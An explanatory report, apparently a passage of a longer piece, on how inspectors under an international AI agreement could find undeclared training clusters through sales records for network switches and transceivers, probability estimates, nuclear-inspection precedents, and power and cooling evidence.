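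Catch-all rules also apply to any product under American jurisdiction if the seller knows that the customer will use it for certain purposes, such as military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Morgan Lewis notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't ignore warning signs. A transceiver manufacturer might therefore need a licence to sell to a military training cluster. It would have much less reason to investigate an order from a bitcoin mine or an unknown trading company.

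An agreement could close this gap by extending the record-keeping duties for accelerators to switches and transceivers above a certain speed. Sellers would have to record the installation address and report large orders. This would burden trade less than the controls on accelerators because it wouldn't require a ban or a licence.

### The plan to bar new Chinese transceivers

The most prominent American proposal on transceivers is the draft ban on new Chinese models from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. Its aim is security rather than detecting hidden clusters, as officials worry that China could use the modules to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. ChinaTalk considers only disruption plausible, because cloud companies encrypt their traffic before it reaches the module.

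The ban would probably use the FCC's Covered List, a register of equipment that the commission considers a threat to national security. Products on the list can't get the authorisation that almost all electronic equipment needs before sale in the United States. The list originally named companies, but since December 2025 it has also included whole types of foreign-made products. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) identifies these as drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots.

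Transceivers had not been added by the end of November 2026. A separate rule that took effect on 13 October bars products containing certain components made by companies on the list, but the largest Chinese transceiver manufacturers aren't on it. AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026) reported on 18 November that the plan was moving forward but that the administration could still drop it. Executives of American technology companies had told officials that compliance could take up to a decade.

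According to Reuters, officials are considering a final version that bans only 3.2 Tb/s modules, which manufacturers are not expected to produce in large numbers until 2028. That version would not affect the 400 and 800 Gb/s modules in today's clusters.

Even a broad ban would not create a tracking system. The FCC authorises models, not individual units, so it has no record of where a particular module ends up. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, and Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) says they must then disclose their ownership and supply chains and present a plan to move production to the United States. These disclosures could help inspectors map the industry, but they include nothing about customers. The ban would also apply only to the American market, so it would not help inspectors find a cluster elsewhere.

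### When the suspected state controls the suppliers

Sellers' records are most useful when the suspected state has no influence over the sellers. A small country without an optics industry has to buy its optical modules abroad, and it can't order Innolight or Coherent to change their records. It can use front companies, but the manufacturers still know how many modules went to each company.

China is the hardest case. Its government could tell a manufacturer to leave a batch of equipment out of its records and deliver it to a domestic site, so inspectors would see no order or customs entry. Huawei could supply both the switches and the accelerators this way.

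Inspectors could try to check Chinese production through the parts that China imports. If they know how many high-end lasers foreign companies sold to Chinese module makers, they can estimate how many modules those makers could have produced. If Chinese companies still make two thirds of the world's modules, they make about 53 million a year. A 1 percent error in the estimate would be 530,000 modules, ten times as many as the example cluster needs. The real error would probably be larger, since the number of lasers per module varies and some lasers fail during production.

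This check will also get weaker as China makes more lasers itself. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in December 2026 that Yuanjie, a Chinese manufacturer of laser chips, had announced its fourth expansion of the year. Its revenue had more than quadrupled in the first three quarters, to 1.6 billion yuan, and in November it had received a single order worth more than that. To detect an unrecorded batch, inspectors would eventually need access to the factories, where they could watch the production lines or compare output with deliveries of other parts.

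The United States has a similar advantage with switches, since Nvidia, Broadcom and Arista are American companies. But it depends on Chinese transceivers, and Innolight and Eoptolink supply the largest American cloud companies. China could therefore use the two suppliers' sales records to check roughly whether American companies are building more clusters than they declare. If the United States banned Chinese transceivers, China would gradually lose this way of checking American compliance.

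## How to weigh a suspicious purchase

Sales records, customs entries and tenders can show an inspector who bought networking parts and how many. How suspicious an order is depends on what else could explain it. A site with declared accelerators needs a network, so the inspector has to check whether it bought more equipment than those accelerators require. A bitcoin mine or a smelter has hardly any use for fast network equipment, so even a small order needs an explanation.

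### Equipment and declared accelerators

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking declared clusters against several years of sales records from chip and server makers. The paper proposes this as a way to trace chips, but the same comparison works with network parts, which Nvidia, Huawei and several other companies it lists also sell.

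Suppose that a site declares 4,096 accelerators, and records show that it bought optical parts for 32,768 link ends. A full network has 6 link ends per accelerator on three tiers and 4 on two. The purchase therefore fits

32,768 / 6 ≈ 5,460 accelerators on three tiers, or 32,768 / 4 = 8,192 on two.

The site has bought enough for 1.3 to 2 times as many accelerators as it declares.

Spares and a storage network could explain the lower figure. A storage network adds about one link end per accelerator, so the declared cluster would need 4,096 × 7 = 28,672 link ends with a three-tier network. The other 4,096 would be spares, equal to 14 percent of the parts in use, which is reasonable for a site planning to run for several years. With a two-tier network, the declared cluster and its storage would need only 20,480 link ends. The remaining 12,288 would equal 60 percent of the parts in use, far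 more than a site needs as spares.

The operator may have a better explanation. If each accelerator connects to two separate two-tier networks, as Cisco recommends for reliability, the site needs 8 link ends per accelerator, or exactly 32,768 in total.

| Network | Accelerators that 32,768 link ends can connect | Multiple of the declared number |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiers, two planes | 4,096 | 1.0 |
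| Three tiers and a storage network | 4,681 | 1.1 |
| Three tiers | 5,461 | 1.3 |
| Two tiers and a storage network | 6,554 | 1.6 |
| Two tiers | 8,192 | 2.0 |
| One port per server, as in Fire-Flyer | 54,600 | 13 |

Counting switches won't distinguish an honest site with 4,096 accelerators and two network planes from a dishonest one with 8,192 accelerators and one plane. With 128-port switches, both sites have 192 switches and 8,192 ports facing the accelerators. But the first site's accelerators draw about 4 MW and the second's draw about 8 MW, so an inspector can tell the sites apart by measuring their electricity use.

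The extra parts may also be in another building, since a hidden site can order through a declared one. The inspector should count the installed modules as well as the purchased ones. If the site has installed 16,384 link ends and can't produce the rest, the inspector has to search elsewhere. If it has installed all of them, the inspector should look for accelerators that the operator hasn't shown. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, where inspectors compare a plant under construction with its design to check for hidden rooms.

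A purchase can also be too small. If the site had bought only a few hundred link ends, its 4,096 accelerators might not be running there. Whether the chips were running on site was also the unanswered question in the Megaspeed case.

### From a find to a probability

An inspector who finds an unexplained purchase wants to know how likely it is that the buyer is hiding a cluster. The following figures are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

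Inspectors have a list of buyers flagged for reasons such as high power use, and 1 in 1,000 of these buyers hides a cluster. A "find" is a record of a buyer purchasing much more fast network equipment than its declared business needs. Of the buyers that hide a cluster, 60 percent produce a find. The other 40 percent avoid one by using false names, old stock or very thin networks.

Suppose 100,000 flagged buyers all claim to be cloud companies. A hundred of them hide a cluster, and 60 of those produce a find. If 2 percent of the 99,900 innocent companies also produce one, because they overbuy or keep poor records, that adds 1,998 finds. Only 60 of the 2,058 finds, or about 3 percent, come from companies hiding a cluster.

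If the 100,000 buyers all claim to be bitcoin mines instead, there are again 60 real finds. But a mine has no use for this equipment, so perhaps only 0.1 percent of innocent mines, or about 100, produce a find. The probability that a find is real is then 60 out of 160, or about 38 percent.

In general, if p is the share of buyers who hide a cluster, d the probability that such a buyer produces a find, and f the probability that an innocent buyer does, the probability that a find is real is

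p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

The strength of the evidence depends on the cover story, which determines f. Given the same box of transceivers and the same paperwork, a hidden cluster is 13 times as likely at a mine as at a cloud company.

The weak point is the 0.1 percent rate, which inspectors can't easily measure because there are too few mines. Suppose they investigated 137 mines, the number in the official American count, and found no innocent purchase. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3/137, or about 2 percent, and a find at a mine would then be no stronger evidence than one at a cloud company. The case for a low rate rests on the technical argument that mining machines have no data to send each other. It also assumes that inspectors have excluded the mines that are openly moving into AI. If 1 percent of the "mines" on the list are really building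 AI halls that the inspectors haven't heard of, the probability falls from 38 to 6 percent.

The result is equally sensitive to p, the share of flagged mines that hide a cluster. Lowering p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 again gives 6 percent.

Finding no suspicious purchases is weaker evidence than finding one. It lowers the probability of a hidden cluster from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500, for both mines and cloud companies, because 40 percent of hidden clusters would also have clean purchase records.

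A government that understands this calculation would prefer to use a cloud company as cover. The evidence would still be useful, because inspectors can compare the company's networking equipment with the accelerators it declares.

### The accelerators that nobody can place

Inspectors need network records partly because governments don't know where all the accelerators are. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

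Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. One method starts with indictments and press investigations, discounts claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the amount each one sells, and gives 700,000. Both depend heavily on guesses. In the first method, for example, the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

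The worldwide gap may be larger. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are somewhere in China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would trace many of these, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. This estimate is based on judgement rather than a count, and it may include some of the chips that Epoch counts as smuggled, so adding the two figures could count those chips twice.

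Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. A public catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, but it covers only large sites, so a determined intelligence agency could surely locate more.

Network records can show where somebody has connected thousands of accelerators, which matters more to an agreement on large training runs than the total number missing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 466,000 physical chips have been smuggled. Connecting them all in full networks would take 0.9 to 1.4 million transceiver modules, less than 2 percent of a year's worldwide production. But many of the chips probably went to small users. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, enough for 25 to 38 servers. Groups that small need few network parts, so an inspector who tracks switches and transceivers won't find them.

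### Whether the two sets of records are independent

The probability example assumed that 60 percent of hidden clusters produce a find. Inspectors mostly need this to hold for clusters whose accelerators have escaped notice, and the operators of those clusters have good front companies. If the same companies also order the network parts, the true figure might be 10 percent, and the probability for a mine would fall from 38 percent to 9 percent.

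Known smuggling cases give some reason to worry. Epoch AI found that all the diverted chips in the cases it studied had passed through middlemen. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that a front company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Any network cards inside those servers would have gone with them. But Epoch AI's data cover only accelerators, and nobody appears to have published a similar study of who sells switches and transceivers to smugglers.

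Ordinary trade practice suggests how far the routes overlap:

| Part | Usual seller | Same route as the accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards | Server maker, already installed | Nearly always |
| InfiniBand switches | Nvidia and its distributors | Often |
| Ethernet switches | Arista, Cisco, contract manufacturers | Sometimes |
| Transceivers | Module makers or switch makers | Seldom for large buyers |
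| Fibre | Local cable companies and installers | Seldom |

Transceivers are the most useful part because they can leave a separate trail from the accelerators. A buyer in China can order them legally from a domestic factory, so someone with smuggled accelerators has no reason to smuggle the transceivers too. However, only the factory and the Chinese authorities can see the transceiver trail. A buyer elsewhere who orders complete racks from one vendor leaves a single trail, so one false name hides both the accelerators and the transceivers.

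Inspectors could test for independence by comparing lists. Suppose accelerator records lead them to 20 undeclared clusters and network records lead them to 30, with 10 clusters on both lists. The accelerator list then includes a third of the clusters on the network list. If the lists are independent, it also includes about a third of all the clusters, so there are about 60 in total, and 20 of them are on neither list. If both lists come from the same few freight companies, both miss the clusters whose operators used other companies. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.

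### How the nuclear inspectorate uses export reports

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar evidence for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, used to concentrate on declared sites. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) extended its monitoring to equipment. A state that accepts the protocol must report the type, quantity and date of each export of listed equipment, and the location in the receiving country where the buyer intends to use it. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. If the agency asks, the importing country has 60 days to confirm the details.

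Goodman and Stern (2023) explain in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that these export reports help the agency judge whether a country's declarations are consistent and complete. Countries also report each year on the scale of certain domestic activities, so the agency doesn't depend on export reports alone. A similar pair of rules for network equipment would cover a transceiver factory's foreign sales and its total output.

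An AI agreement would need exports to be reported before the goods leave, because the nuclear timetable would be too slow. Under that timetable, an export on the first day of a quarter can go unreported for about 150 days, and the importer's confirmation can take the total to 210. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents needs 117 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that their proposed agreement would allow in a training run. A cluster of 10,000 needs little more than one day.

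Under the American government's Blue Lantern programme, officials check the buyers of some arms exports before granting a licence, again before shipment, and once more after delivery. Wasil and colleagues present the programme as a model for AI hardware.

In November 2004, the IAEA set up a unit to analyse covert nuclear trade. Earlier that year, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had admitted to selling centrifuge technology abroad. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how an analyst compares what a country has declared with national trade statistics, the United Nations' Comtrade database and industry websites, looking for differences in quantities, dates, addresses and descriptions of sites. The agency monitors uranium and reactor parts regularly, but examines products with many innocent uses, such as lasers, pressure gauges and carbon fibre, case by case.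 Transceivers would belong in the second group. When analysts find an outlier, the agency questions the country or sends inspectors.

Trade analysis has not replaced other sources. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

### Pakistan's inverters and Iraq's tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed, and its motor needs alternating current at a higher frequency than the public grid supplies. Inverters produce that current. In 1978 Pakistan bought inverters in Britain from a subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric. The cover story was that they were for a textile mill, which was plausible because textile machines also use inverters. After a member of parliament asked about the order, the British government put such inverters under export control,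 but the first ones had already left. Pakistan then bought components, some in Canada, to build its own.

The purchase did point to a secret enrichment plant, but governments acted too late, and the buyer changed what it ordered. A list that covered transceivers but not their parts would leave the same gap, although assembling fast transceivers from parts is hard for a country without an optics industry.

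In the other well-known case, American intelligence misjudged an attempted purchase. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, citing the strong alloy, the tight tolerances and Iraq's efforts to keep the purchase quiet. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy disagreed. They thought the tubes were poorly suited to a centrifuge but well suited to an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made from the same alloy. Most American agencies still sided with the CIA in the official estimate of October 2002.

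IAEA inspectors in Iraq examined the rocket programme's design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. In March 2003 the agency's director told the United Nations Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of any use for the tubes except rockets. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. American investigators who searched the country afterwards also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

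The CIA underestimated f, the probability of seeing the same purchase without a centrifuge programme. A rocket factory would have ordered much the same tubes. Iraq's secrecy about the tubes was weak evidence, because UN sanctions prohibited it from importing them for either purpose. Anyone who finds fast switches at a supposed mine should therefore look for other explanations, such as a university tenant, a planned AI hall or a reseller with a warehouse at the same address. Secrecy can also have nothing to do with a hidden cluster, since companies hide orders from competitors and smugglers hide goods they only mean to resell.

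The people who judged the tubes correctly knew how centrifuges work. Similarly, a customs analyst may know that a switch has 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, but still needs a network engineer to judge whether the switch and the parts ordered with it suit a simulation centre, a storage system or a training cluster.

### Buildings, power and cooling

At least for a large cluster, the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment are easier to observe than the network. Satellite images can't show the switches inside, and the heavy traffic of training stays within the building.

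Cooling is the most distinctive of the three. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The cluster fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American figures showing that only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel are enough. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

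They also cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study with few small sites, and nobody had tried to hide them. A government could put a cluster underground or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, pump its heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

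High power use is easy to notice but hard to interpret. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 MW range from 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and smelters, chip factories, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw a steady load of that size. Scher and colleagues note that the transmission lines for such sites are visible even in public satellite images, and that burying them would be slow and also visible. But an operator could avoid the grid by generating power on site.

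How suspicious each sign is depends on what the site claims to be:

| Sign of a 10 MW cluster | Visible from outside? | At a supposed bitcoin mine | At a supposed factory | At a commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Yes | Plausible | Plausible | Expected |
| Steady power | Partly | Expected | Often expected | Expected |
| Chillers or cooling towers | Yes | Unusual | Depends on the industry | Expected |
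| Accelerators | No | Hard to explain | Hard to explain beyond a few | Must match the declaration |
| Fast network | No | Hard to explain | Hard to explain beyond a few links | Must match the declaration |

Accelerators are harder to hide than the network, provided that somebody has tracked them from the start, because they cost far more, come from fewer factories and are harder to do without. An operator can build a thin network, or split a cluster into groups with one switch each, but has no comparable way to train a large model in a reasonable time with few accelerators. The claim that the network is the hardest feature to hide confuses concealing equipment with explaining it away once somebody has found it. The network is physically one of the easiest features to conceal, because it is indoors, makes little noise and weighs little. It is hard to explain away, but so are the accelerators.

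For medium-sized clusters, networking equipment is better evidence than a site's appearance or power load. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators looks like a hotel from above, and its 1 MW load is unremarkable. But its two-tier network needs about 4,000 link ends, or 2,000 twin-port modules, which neither a hotel nor a mine would use. At 100 accelerators this advantage disappears, since one large switch can connect them all.

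### The order of follow-up

The first response to an unexplained purchase should be to ask the buyer about it. Asking takes little effort, and most such purchases by cloud companies will have an innocent explanation. Under the IAEA protocol, the agency must let a country clarify an inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The agency may not draw conclusions until the country has had that chance.

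An answer is useful if inspectors can check it. The operator with 4,096 accelerators and 32,768 link ends could provide a network diagram, the modules' serial numbers and the location of the spares. The claim "We bought them for future expansion" is harder to check, though if it is true, the modules should still be in their boxes. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation if a country refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

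Asking about a purchase also warns the operator, so inspectors should first collect satellite images and, where they can, electricity records. How long they can wait for a reply depends on the limit they are enforcing. Scher and colleagues estimate that 4,096 undeclared H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A run the size of GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take the same chips about six months.

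Inspectors can next check power and cooling, often without entering the building. At a declared site, they compare the load with the number of accelerators. At a supposed mine, the load alone can't show whether the site is really mining, so they compare it with the mine's output, which Baker and colleagues point out can be verified quickly and with near-certainty. Large chillers at a mine also need an explanation, although some miners use liquid cooling. Sensors near the site can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, but Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to find a site.

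These checks can greatly change the probability of a hidden cluster. Suppose half of all hidden clusters fail the comparison of power and mining output because the operator didn't arrange enough real mining elsewhere, while 5 percent of innocent mines fail it because of breakdowns or bad records. If a mine with an unexplained purchase also fails, the probability of a hidden cluster rises from 38 to 86 percent. If it passes, the probability falls to 24 percent. Both results assume that the check is independent of the purchase records. A second document from the same front company would not be, so it would add almost nothing.

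The last step is an inspection. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise a data centre as soon as they are inside, so a visit would show whether a supposed mine or smelter is really a data centre. They would even consider sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. At a commercial cloud facility, inspectors have to count the accelerators and may have to measure the traffic between servers to learn what they are being used for.

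Under the IAEA protocol, inspectors normally give a country at least 24 hours' notice. That much notice is workable for nuclear inspections because inspectors can take samples from the surroundings, and uranium leaves traces that are hard to clean up. Network switches leave no such traces, and a prepared crew could remove a good deal of network equipment in a day. The crew could not remove the chillers, transformers or heavy power distribution in that time, so inspectors who arrive at an empty hall should look at those.

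One visit to the buyer may not be enough to clear a suspicious purchase. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips by a broker called William. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

Inspectors also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they visit a site. In the probability example, they would visit about 34 cloud companies, but fewer than three mines, for each hidden cluster they found. If every visit counts as an accusation, governments may avoid requesting any. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but that no country has ever done so. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by setting the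 triggers for a visit in advance, such as any purchase of more than 1.5 times the equipment that a site's declared accelerators need, and by also inspecting some sites at random.
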